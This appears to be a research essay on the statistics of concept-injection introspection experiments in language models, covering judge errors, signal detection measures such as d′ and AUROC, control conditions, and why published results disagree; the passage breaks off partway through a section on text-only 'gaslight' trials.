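When f is close to zero, most of the measured rate comes from the second term. If the model raises a false alarm on 1 trial in 1,000 and the judge marks 1% of denials YES, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and nearly all of the recorded false alarms are the judge's mistakes. The same judge would raise a hit rate of 20% only to about 20.8%, assuming it missed no real claims.

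Judging errors change how strongly a "yes" from the model seems to indicate an injection. With equal numbers of injection and no-injection trials, a 20% hit rate and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 99.5% of yeses come from injection trials. If the judge is right 99% of the time, a researcher using the measured rates would estimate about 95%. With such a judge, the researcher can't show that a model's false-alarm rate is well below 1%, however many controls they run.

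If the judge marks no claims in 100 control trials, false alarms and denials wrongly marked as claims together probably occur on less than 3.6% of such trials. But the judge could still be missing real claims, and a judge that missed all of them would produce a count of zero for any model.

Judge errors may also be more common on injection trials, because an injected concept can affect what a denial says. Under a "mirrors" injection, Gemma3-27B denied any injected thought and then wrote about the limits of self-perception. A judge might misread that as a claim to have noticed something unusual. An ordinary denial on a control trial is harder to misread in this way, so these mistakes would raise the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may introduce systematic biases.

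The easiest remedy is to read by hand every control answer that the judge marks YES. There will be only a few if the false-alarm rate is near zero. Reading a random sample of the NO answers would show whether the judge misses claims. Injection trials need the same two checks. The person reading shouldn't know which trials had an injection.

Another option is to replace the judge with a fixed answer format that a simple program can read, such as starting the answer with a number, as in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. But the format can change the model's behaviour. When Macar and colleagues required the format "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma3-27B detected far fewer injections, though Qwen3-235B did not.

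### Reporting the best of many settings

Reporting the best of many combinations of layer and strength inflates the hit rate, and the effect can be large.

In an invented example, a model says yes on 10% of trials at each of 40 settings, and a researcher runs 50 trials per setting. The model would average 5 yes answers per setting, but the highest count among the 40 would typically be about 10. If the researcher reported only that setting, the hit rate would appear to be about 20% when the real rate is 10%.

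Choosing the best layer and strength doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because no-injection trials have neither. If the model in the example also says yes on 10% of control trials, its 20% hit rate will be compared with a 10% false-alarm rate, and it will seem to detect injections when it doesn't. This can't happen with a model that never says yes without a real detection, because if it detects nothing, even its best setting will show no yeses. The problem is therefore most serious for models with frequent false alarms, such as some of the helpful-only variants that Lindsey tested.

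The 20% rate for Claude Opus 4.1 probably isn't inflated by much, because two neighbouring injection strengths gave about the same rate, as expected from a real effect. Lindsey also ran 50 trials with a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model succeeded on 18% of them.

Lederman and Mahowald instead kept an injection strength only if its detection rate reached 25% at the best layer, which left strengths 7 to 10 for Llama. Their average rates for Llama therefore cover only strengths already known to work, and would have been lower if they had included strengths 3 to 6.

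The standard remedy is to choose the setting on one set of trials and measure the rate on another. Singh and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. For Llama-3.1-70B, they searched 10 layers and 5 strengths, with 500 injection trials for each of the 50 combinations. They then reran the best combination with 250 new trials for each of their 32 concepts, or 8,000 in all. If that combination had won the search through lucky sampling, its rate would have dropped in the rerun.

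The rerun used the same 32 concepts as the search, so a layer and strength that happened to suit those concepts would keep their advantage. This could matter because detection varied considerably between concepts. Choosing the layer and strength with half of the concepts and testing on the other half would remove that advantage too.

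## Separating sensitivity from readiness to say yes

A model can raise its hit rate just by saying yes more often, but its false-alarm rate then rises too. This makes it hard to compare two models when one has more hits and the other has fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well a model tells injection trials from control trials and how readily it says yes.

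In older studies, people seemed to have a higher threshold for perceiving swear words than neutral words. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that people may have perceived the swear words just as well but reported them more cautiously, because wrongly reporting one is embarrassing. A language model that rarely reports injected thoughts could likewise be insensitive to them or just reluctant to report them.

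### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives the observer evidence that a single number can represent, and that the observer says yes when this number exceeds a threshold. For a language model, the evidence might be how strongly its activations favour "yes" over "no" at the start of the answer. This varies between trials, so injection and no-injection trials each have a distribution of evidence. If the model is sensitive to injections, the evidence tends to be higher on injection trials. The two distributions usually overlap, so no threshold sorts every trial correctly.

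In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, the evidence has a mean of 0 on trials without a signal and 2 on trials with one, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. With a threshold of 0.5, the hit rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate is 30.9%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the hit rate to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, even though the evidence is the same.

### Calculating d′ and c

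A researcher sees only the two rates and has to work back to the distributions. The function z does this. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the means. It is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one that says yes readily. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −0.5. A threshold of 1.5 gives very different hit and false-alarm rates but the same sensitivity, d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, with c = 0.5.

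Two models with the same accuracy can have different thresholds for saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models decide when to call an external tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

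A model that always says yes has H = F = 100%. Since z(100%) is infinite, the formula gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so researchers set d′ to 0 by convention. Zero is reasonable because the answers give no information about which trials contained an injection. The same convention applies to a model that never says yes.

A negative d′ means the model answers yes more often when there is no signal than when there is one. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or the model may be consistently reversing its answers, in which case it still has the information needed to answer correctly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a word had come from the user or from the model itself, and found that corrective feedback led Gemma3-12B to swap its answers.

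The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular word. To separate this preference from caution, Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "no" meant acting. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for answering "no". The other 12 remained cautious after correcting for that preference. In a concept-injection experiment, a researcher could ask "Was this a control trial?", so that the model has to answer "no" to claim an injection.

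### When the false-alarm count is zero

Since z(0%) is minus infinity, a model with some hits and no false alarms has an infinite d′. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts. The log-linear rule adds half a "yes" and one trial to each kind of trial, whether or not a count is zero:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) ÷ (number of trials + 1)

For example, a model might score 10 hits in 50 injection trials and 0 false alarms in 100 no-injection trials. These counts resemble Lindsey's result for Claude Opus 4.1, if the 100 control trials were all for that model. The corrected rates are 10.5 ÷ 51 = 20.6% and 0.5 ÷ 101 = 0.5%, with z values of −0.82 and −2.58, which give a d′ of about 1.76 and a c of about 1.70.

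The next table keeps the 10 hits in 50 and changes only the number of control trials. The last column replaces the corrected false-alarm rate with the upper end of its 95% interval and leaves the hit rate at 20%.

| No-injection trials, with no false alarms | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ | c | d′ at the upper limit of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.61% | 1.32 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
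| 100 | 0.50% | 1.76 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.84 |

The model could be identical in all three rows. Its d′ nearly doubles because the researcher ran more controls, and with 10,000 controls it would be 3.07. When there are no false alarms, d′ therefore largely reflects the number of control trials, and comparing such values between papers that ran different numbers is misleading. The last column is safer to quote because it shows how low d′ could plausibly be, given the controls. The data don't put an upper limit on d′, since the true false-alarm rate might be zero.

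Another common correction, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of exactly 0% or 100%. It replaces a count of 0 with 0.5 and a count of N with N − 0.5, where N is the number of trials. For the example with 100 controls, it gives a d′ of 1.73 instead of 1.76. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated thousands of experiments in which the true d′ was known. The average estimate from the log-linear rule was always too low, while the average from the 1/(2N) rule was usually further off and could be too high or too low.

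Both rules did worse as the threshold became more extreme. When the true d′ was 1 and the simulated observer said yes on 95% of trials without a signal, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 with 100 trials. The mathematics is symmetrical, so the same error would affect a very cautious observer with a hit rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which is roughly how production models answer.

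Even if estimates of d′ are too low on average, a single estimate can be too high. Suppose a model's true hit rate is 20% and its true false-alarm rate is 2%, so its true d′ is 1.21. It has a 13% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 control trials. If that happens and it scores 10 hits in 50 injection trials, its estimated d′ is 1.76.

The log-linear rule can also produce a positive d′ without any evidence of sensitivity when there are more control trials than injection trials. A model that never says yes in 50 injection trials and 1,000 control trials gets a corrected hit rate of 0.98% and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which give a d′ of 0.96. Using equal numbers of injection and control trials prevents this.

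The rule also changes the criterion, c. If a model says yes on 1 of 50 trials of each kind, the correction lowers its c from 2.05 to 1.89. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on how emotional steering affects a model's judgements of building damage, justifies correcting both rates on the grounds that the correction then can't bias c, which is too optimistic for a cautious model.

### Unequal spread

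The d′ formula measures sensitivity separately from the threshold only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal standard deviations the more doubtful assumption, and point out that a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to test it.

In concept-injection experiments, the evidence is almost certainly more spread out on injection trials than on control trials. With a fixed prompt and no injection, the model starts its answer from the same activations every time. On injection trials, those activations depend on the concept. Gemma3-27B, for example, detected some concepts nearly every time and others never.

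Suppose injections double the spread of the evidence but leave its mean unchanged. If the threshold is two no-injection standard deviations above the mean, the false-alarm rate is 2.3%, the hit rate is 15.9% and d′ is 1. If the threshold is at the mean, both rates are 50% and d′ is 0. A model with the higher threshold gives informative yeses, because such extreme evidence is much rarer without an injection. But its d′ of 1 depends on that threshold, so differences in d′ between a cautious production model and a less cautious variant may come partly from their thresholds.

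### Why H − F and d′ can disagree

Papers on concept injection more often report the difference H − F or an equivalent measure. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which studies whether models can detect earlier injections, uses the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. This average equals 50% plus half of H − F.

The two measures always agree on whether a model does better than chance, because d′ is positive exactly when H is greater than F. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model counts as having introspective awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, and either measure would give the same verdict. They can disagree about which of two models is better, as with this invented pair:

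| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 1.48 |
| Model B | 60% | 35% | 25 points | 0.64 |

To rank the two models, we need to know what their hit rates would be if their false-alarm rates were equal. Each measure relies on a different assumption to estimate them, as Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*.

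Using H − F assumes that detection is all or nothing: the model either detects the injection or guesses, and the false-alarm rate shows how often it guesses yes. If model B became cautious enough to lower its false-alarm rate by 34 points, to 1%, its hit rate would fall by the same amount, to 26%, and it would still beat model A. Using d′ assumes that evidence comes in degrees and is normally distributed. Under that assumption, the same change would lower model B's hit rate to about 5%, far behind model A. The four rates in the table can't show which prediction is right.

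H − F and d′ can also both be wrong at once. In a made-up case from Brady and colleagues, Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 pictures he has seen and wrongly claims to recognise 500 of 1,000 new ones. John's figures are 800 and 150, so he has the higher H − F (65 points against 40) and the higher d′ (1.88 against 1.28). But when Tim applies a stricter threshold to the same memories, his figures become 850 and 100, giving him more hits and fewer false alarms than John. Tim's d′ rises to 2.32 without any change in his memory, because his evidence doesn't follow the equal-spread normal model that d′ assumes.

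For models that differ greatly in how often they say yes, it would be unwise to rest a ranking on either number alone.

### Graded scores

One way to separate sensitivity from readiness to say yes is to record the probability that a model gives to "yes" as its next token, even if the model goes on to say no. This probability gives more detail than the answer alone, and researchers can apply any threshold to it afterwards.

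Here are some invented probabilities of "yes" from five trials of each kind:

| | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Injection trials | 40%, 30%, 12%, 8%, 3% |
| No-injection trials | 10%, 5%, 4%, 2%, 1% |

A model that always gives its more likely answer would say no on all ten trials, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be zero. Lowering the threshold for saying yes to 11% gives a hit rate of 3 in 5 with no false alarms. At 6%, the hit rate is 4 in 5 and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 5. At 2.5%, they are 5 in 5 and 3 in 5. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A yes/no experiment gives only one point on this curve.

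The area under this curve is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random injection trial has a higher score than a random no-injection trial, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(injection score > no-injection score) + ½P(scores equal)

The invented scores form 25 pairs, and the injection trial has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Chance is 0.5. The calculation doesn't use a threshold or assume that the scores follow normal curves.

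AUROC needs varied control trials. If every no-injection trial uses the same prompt, the probability of "yes" is the same each time. The AUROC is then just the share of injections that raise the probability above that value (plus half of any ties), and another prompt might give a quite different result.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses another graded score, based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. The score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", minus the same difference measured without an injection. Subtracting the no-injection difference removes the model's ordinary preference for one answer. If every trial has the same prompt, this doesn't change the AUROC, because it shifts every score by the same amount.

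Logits show changes that are almost invisible in probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.9 percentage points but increases the logit difference between them by 2.3. A rise from 50% to 50.9% is the same size in percentage points but increases the logit difference by only 0.04. Measures based on logits can therefore reveal sensitivity in a model that almost never claims an injection. They can also make an effect look important when it would hardly change what the model says.

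Stated confidence works similarly. If the model rates from 1 to 6 how confident it is that something was injected, the ratings give five thresholds and five points on the curve. Stanislaw and Todorov explain how to use these points to test for equal spread. When a researcher plots z(H) against z(F), the slope is the standard deviation on no-injection trials divided by the standard deviation on injection trials. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and a slope of 0.5 means that injection doubles the spread.

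A model's confidence can contain information that its yes-or-no answers don't. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), one model gave the same answer on every scorable trial, but its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

With graded scores, the result doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, but the scores don't show why they rose. An injection that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question would also produce a high AUROC, so control questions are still necessary.

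### Forced choice

A researcher can also avoid yes/no questions. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, each trial contains one signal and one non-signal, and the observer says which is which. For example, the researcher could show the model two sentences, inject a concept during one of them and ask which sentence had the injection. The model has to pick one, so a reluctance to claim injections doesn't lower its score. In some injection experiments, researchers already ask the model where the injection occurred this way.

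If the model has no preference between the two positions, its expected accuracy equals the AUROC. If the assumptions behind d′ also hold, that accuracy is the share of a standard normal curve below d′ ÷ √2. The three d′ values in the earlier table, 1.32, 1.76 and 2.47, give predicted accuracies of 82%, 89% and 96%. All three predictions come from the same ten hits and from controls with no false alarms, so a forced-choice test could help show which is closest.

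Brady and colleagues recommend forced choice as the default for memory experiments that only need to measure performance, and ROC curves where yes/no questions are unavoidable. In forced choice, a model may still prefer the first sentence to the second, so the injection should occur equally often in each. A larger drawback is that forced choice can't measure false alarms, because the model is always told that one of the sentences contains an injection.

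### When there seems to be no effect

A hit rate that isn't significantly above the false-alarm rate doesn't show that the model is insensitive. The experiment may have been too small.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in online groups and then judge whether their teammates were human or AI. Participants' d′, which measures sensitivity separately from readiness to say yes, was 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), and the researchers concluded that people couldn't tell humans from AI above chance. But the interval only just includes zero and also includes values around 0.25, so a small real ability is at least as plausible as none.

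An equivalence test checks whether the effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, such as a d′ of 0.25, and runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect at or above the margin and the other against an effect at or below minus the margin. If the researcher can reject both, the data support an effect between these two limits. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them.

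The 90% interval for the teammate data runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.23, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 but fail one with a margin of 0.2. The interval also just excludes zero, which makes the data better evidence that people had a slight ability than that they had none.

The choice of margin is open to argument, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can make almost any result pass. Ferrara instead reports the smallest margin that the data support. For an AUROC estimate slightly above chance, and tests at the 5% level, that is

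smallest margin = estimate − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

Ferrara used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, enough to bound the AUROC advantage below 0.15 percentage points. Ordinary significance tests are of little use with that many trials, because even a trivial difference from chance can be statistically significant.

Most injection experiments are too small to establish that a model is unable to detect injections. Ferrara's simulations suggest that with 32 test items, a 95% interval for d′ is about 1.2 wide on average. An estimate of zero would then leave open anything from about −0.6 to 0.6, and a d′ of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66.

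### What a "yes" is worth

If half of the trials contain an injection, the chance that a "yes" is right is H ÷ (H + F), as explained earlier. The general formula also needs the base rate, π, which is the share of all trials that contain an injection:

chance that a "yes" is right = πH ÷ [πH + (1 − π)F]

Suppose the hit rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 3%. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "yes" is right 87% of the time. If only one trial in a hundred contains an injection, a "yes" is right about 6% of the time, even though the model's sensitivity and threshold are the same. In 10,000 such trials, the 100 with an injection produce 20 yeses, and the 9,900 without one produce 297.

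If the hit rate stayed at 20%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for a "yes" to be right 87% of the time at the lower base rate. Showing a rate this low would take about 12,000 control trials without a false alarm.

The base rate, π, also affects where the threshold should be. To get the most trials right, an observer should say yes when the evidence is more than (1 − π) ÷ π times as likely with an injection as without one. At a base rate of one half, that ratio is 1 and the best criterion is c = 0. At one in a hundred, the ratio is 99, so the observer should require much stronger evidence before saying yes.

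Lindsey's prompt, like the one in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection. Under the equal-spread model, the likelihood ratio at which an observer switches to "yes" is e raised to the power c × d′. This is about 20 for the example with 10 hits in 50 injection trials and no false alarms in 100 controls. The model is answering as if only about one trial in 21 contained an injection, or as if a false claim were about 20 times as bad as a miss. With 30 controls instead of 100, the ratio would be about 7, so the exact figure depends heavily on the number of controls. In both cases, the model is considerably more cautious than the announced base rate warrants.

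## Sham injections and matched disturbances

No-injection trials measure how often a model reports detecting something when its activations are untouched, but they don't show what causes a yes when a researcher does inject a concept. A yes under a "bread" injection might depend on the concept of bread, on any large enough disturbance to the activations, or on anything unusual in the conversation, including its text. To distinguish these causes, researchers need trials that disturb the model without injecting a meaningful concept.

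Researchers use the term "sham injection" in two senses. In some papers, it means adding something other than a meaningful concept vector, such as a random direction. In others, it means a trial with no injection, as in Ferrara's sham runs, which leave the model unaltered. The distinction matters when interpreting a claim that a model "never reports shams", because ignoring a random disturbance is much harder than reporting nothing when nothing has happened.

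### When a yes to a random vector is correct

Whether a model is wrong to say yes to a random vector depends on the question.

| What the researcher did | A yes to "Did anything alter your activations?" | A yes to "Did someone inject a concept?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False alarm | False alarm |
| Added a concept vector | Hit | Hit |
| Added a random vector | Hit | False alarm |
| Wrote text urging the model to think about bread | False alarm | False alarm |

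Lindsey's prompt doesn't exactly match either of the two questions. Lindsey asks the model about an "injected thought" and explains that each thought concerns a specific word, so a random vector isn't strictly a thought. But if a model detects a disturbance and can only answer yes or no, yes is the more informative answer.

It is therefore best to report the rate for random vectors separately. Suppose a model says yes on 60% of concept trials, 60% of random-vector trials and no trials without an injection. It detects disturbances well, since it never says yes without an injection, but it shows no sensitivity to concepts, since it says yes just as often to random vectors. Pooling equal numbers of the two kinds of control trial would give a single false-alarm rate of 30% and hide both results.

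### Random and negated vectors

To make a random vector, a researcher draws its numbers at random and scales it to a chosen length. Lindsey injected random vectors of the same length as concept vectors at strength 8 and recorded claims of detection on 9 of 100 trials. The 100 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. If those trials were all run on the same model, a difference of nine to none would occur by chance only about once in 600 experiments, so random vectors seem to produce some claims of detection.

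Claude Opus 4.1 did better with concept vectors at lower strengths, both detecting and naming about 20% of them at strengths 2 and 4. If random and concept vectors were equally common and these rates applied, about 69% of yes answers would come from concept vectors. A yes would then be strong evidence that someone had added a vector, but much weaker evidence that the vector represented a concept.

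Part of the difference in detection rate between random and concept vectors is geometric. In a space with n dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/√n of its length along any fixed direction. In Gemma3-27B, where n is 5,376, that is about 1.4% along the direction for bread or any other single concept. If later layers respond mainly to the directions they use, a random vector will disturb them less than a concept vector of the same length. The lower rate for random vectors could then reflect a weaker disturbance, even if the model responds to disturbances in general rather than to concepts specifically.

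A negated concept vector avoids this problem because it lies along the same line as the original. The researcher subtracts the vector instead of adding it:

h → h − αv

In the earlier toy example, the vector for bread was (1, 0, 4), so its negation is (−1, 0, −4). The negated vector has the same length but moves the activations away from bread, and "the opposite of bread" has no obvious meaning. If the model detected injections by finding an unexpected concept among its activations, it should be bad at detecting negated vectors.

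Lindsey found that negated concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, and saw no pattern in the words the model named. This suggests a model can report an injection even when there is no identifiable concept. It fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content. But a negated vector might still add some meaning, because subtracting the vector for one word may push the model towards whatever the baseline words have in common.

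### Matching length and matching damage

Most random controls in this field match the length, or norm, of the injected vector. Ferrara lists Lindsey's among them, along with those in the revised version of Rivera's paper, written with David Africa. Matching the length is important when a researcher has trained a model to report injections, because the model could have learned to report any large vector. Injecting a vector of the same length that doesn't line up with any concept would show whether it had.

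A random vector and a concept vector of the same length can still change the length of the activations by different amounts. If the original activations have length 10 and the added vector has length 4, their sum has length 14 when the two point the same way, 6 when they point in opposite directions, and about 10.8 when they are at right angles. A random vector will nearly always be close to a right angle with the activations, but a concept vector may not be. A model whose answers depended on the length of the sum could therefore respond differently to the two vectors without any sensitivity to concepts.

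Ferrara proposes matching how much each disturbance changes the output. The researcher records the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the disturbance, then measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

A researcher adjusts the strength of the random vector until its average Jensen-Shannon divergence equals that of the real intervention. This divergence measures how much a disturbance changes the model's token probabilities. It equals ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where P and Q are the probabilities with and without the disturbance, M is their average, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log(P ÷ M) over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the disturbance has no effect on the probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a change from 90% and 10% to 50% and 50% gives a divergence of about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

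An impact-matched control prevents a model from scoring well merely by reacting to how badly its output has been disrupted. However, it matches only the change in next-token probabilities. Two disturbances can change these probabilities by the same amount and still have quite different effects on the model's internal activations, and those effects might influence its report.

### Eight small models and no detection

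Ferrara used this control in the largest negative study so far, published in August 2026. The study covers eight open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and includes more than 78,000 measurements.

Each trial began with an item from an existing benchmark, such as a grade-school arithmetic problem. Ferrara ran the model on the item twice, once normally and once with an intervention, then asked it whether its computation had changed. Ferrara also asked how confident the model was, where the change had occurred and what kind of thing had changed. Every model received the same instruction to act as a careful introspection assistant and answer in a structured format.

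The main comparison altered the residual stream at layer 16. The available interventions zeroed activations, scaled them, added noise or replaced them. None added a concept with a known name, so Ferrara couldn't score whether a model identified the content of the change.

Besides the altered and unaltered runs, there was a condition that used a random direction and another that gave only the visible text to a separate, unaltered copy of the model. This copy, which Ferrara calls a text-only observer, shows how much a reader could infer without access to the altered activations. When the question came before the model had answered the benchmark item, the observer received only the item, so it tested whether the prompt revealed the answer. Ferrara also planned to use a stronger model and a trained classifier as observers, but the main results rely on the unaltered copy.

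Matching the random directions to the intervention by divergence worked for only one of the two models where it was tried. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average divergence was 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.080 for the random direction and 0.057 for the intervention, so the random direction disrupted the output about 40% more. The other six models had random directions matched only on length.

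None of the eight models distinguished altered from unaltered runs better than chance. The most precise estimate is an AUROC of about 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of runs on only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. An equivalence test puts the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The comparison across all eight models has 508 pairs, including only 10 for the smallest model and 12 for a DeepSeek model whose long reasoning often used up its answer limit. It gave a pooled d′ of 0.00, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

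Ferrara also varied the intervention in three of the models, at layers ranging from 8 to 31. The targets included individual attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and features that a separate tool had extracted from the activations. The AUROC was 0.5036, and no layer or type of intervention made a clear difference.

The tight bound partly reflects how little the answers varied. On every scorable trial in the eight-model comparison, with or without an intervention, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change. Mistral-7B reported a change on 94.9% of trials with an intervention and 89.5% of trials without one. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. More trials narrow the interval around that value, but they don't reveal any evidence too weak to change the model's answer.

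Ferrara ran all models at a temperature of 0, which makes constant answers more likely. A model would still never answer "changed" if an intervention raised the probability of that answer from 1% to 20%. The equivalence bound is therefore good evidence about two models' answers under these settings, but much weaker evidence about whether their probabilities shifted.

The result also depended on how unreadable answers were scored. Ferrara dropped pairs in which either answer was unreadable, which gave a pooled d′ of 0.004. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change gave a d′ of −0.122, because interventions made answers unreadable more often. The effect isn't evidence of detection, since its sign depends on the scoring method.

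### Signs that the models carried the information

A negative result means little if the test would miss a real ability. To check this, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. The fine-tuned model reported a change on all 100 altered runs and on none of 100 unaltered runs, for a d′ of 5.15. This is the highest score possible with 100 trials of each kind under the 1/(2N) correction. The questions and scoring can therefore register detection in a model trained to provide it.

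Ferrara also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell altered from unaltered runs using the model's activations. At layer 16, the probes were right on 95.8% of new examples for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. At the later layers Ferrara tried, including the last layer before Mistral's answer, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. The information was therefore available late enough to affect the models' reports.

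Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. That is reasonable for these models, but the probe was trained to detect the intervention from 144 labelled examples, while the model had to recognise an unfamiliar change without any. The fine-tuned model shows that training can close the gap.

Qwen2.5-7B's confidence seems to have partly distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones without any training. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.620 on altered runs and 0.858 on unaltered ones. The AUROC was 0.647, with an interval from 0.572 to 0.723. Ferrara selected this model as the strongest of eight, but correcting for eight comparisons wouldn't remove an effect of that size if the interval is right.

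The interval may be too narrow, though, because Ferrara calculated it as if all 190 answers were independent, when they come from only 24 benchmark items, each run several times. If repeats of the same item gave nearly identical confidences, the correct interval would be about twice as wide and would barely include chance. The signal is worth testing on more items. A control question would also help, because an intervention might lower the model's confidence in any answer.

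The random-direction runs give a more direct reason to think the reports carried some information. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 4 of 88 unaltered runs and 6 of 90 runs with the main intervention, but on 38% of runs with a random direction. Ferrara asked whether the computation had changed, so "yes" was the correct answer on those runs. Treating the random directions as the signal gives a d′ of about 1.4. Even if only the 24 items counted as independent observations, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

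Other models also reported a change more often after random directions than after the main intervention. The rates were 58.0% against 29.5% for Phi-4, and 71.1% against 50.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general, without access to the particular object altered. But the detection question is meant to test for a response to disturbance. Ferrara's comparison can't exclude the main alternative, that random directions push these models towards answering "changed" whatever the question.

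### Why the results clash

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate hit rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, and Lederman and Mahowald found that two much larger models detected injections. Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, since Ferrara's largest model has 15 billion parameters and Gemma3-27B has 27 billion.

Size can't be the whole explanation. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no effect in a model with 405 billion parameters. Its author takes this to rule out introspection as a general property of large post-trained models, and suspects that Anthropic's post-training explains Lindsey's results. But Llama 3.1 405B is one of the two models in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection. They counted any coherent claim of detection, while the post used a stricter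 criterion. Because the same model gave such different results, the procedure is a more likely cause than the model's size.

The type of intervention is at least as plausible an explanation. Most studies with positive results add a vector for a familiar concept, which pushes the model towards something it can name, whereas setting activations to zero or scaling them removes or distorts information. Lindsey's results with random vectors show that detection depends on the direction of a disturbance as well as its size. GLM-4-9B also reacted very differently to Ferrara's two kinds of intervention.

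Lindsey and several later researchers searched many layers and strengths for the combination with the best detection, whereas Ferrara tested five of the eight models at only one layer and one strength. Lindsey's injection also continued while the model wrote its answer. Ferrara's interventions changed how the model processed the prompt but stopped before it generated later tokens, so a report had to rely on the lasting effects of that change.

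The prompts differ even more. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts and asks only about those. Ferrara asks about a changed computation alongside an unrelated benchmark item and requires a structured answer. When Macar and colleagues tried a fixed format, detection in Gemma3-27B fell sharply, so a similar effect in smaller models wouldn't be surprising.

Changing one of these factors at a time could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could inject concept vectors into Ferrara's small models using Lindsey's prompt, and apply Ferrara's interventions to Gemma3-27B. If the small models reported concept vectors but not zeroed activations under the same prompt, the type of intervention would be responsible. If they reported neither, even at well-chosen strengths, a difference in size or training would become a more likely explanation.

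A concept-injection experiment should record the logits for "yes" and "no" as well as the final answers. The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy* reruns concept injection on 14 open models from five families, and its author argues that comparing differences in logits is a cleaner test than comparing answer rates. Comparing logits would also help with models that always give the same answer.

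### When only the text pushes a concept

Injecting random vectors tests whether a model responds to disturbances other than concepts, but not whether it can tell a change to its activations from unusual text, because the text is the same in every condition. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, first released in May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition called "gaslight" to test that distinction.

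In the gaslight trials, the researchers injected nothing. Instead, they tried to push the model towards one concept by adding about 20 lines, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi", before the usual description of the experiment. They used the same 32 concepts as for the injections, with 500 samples per concept.

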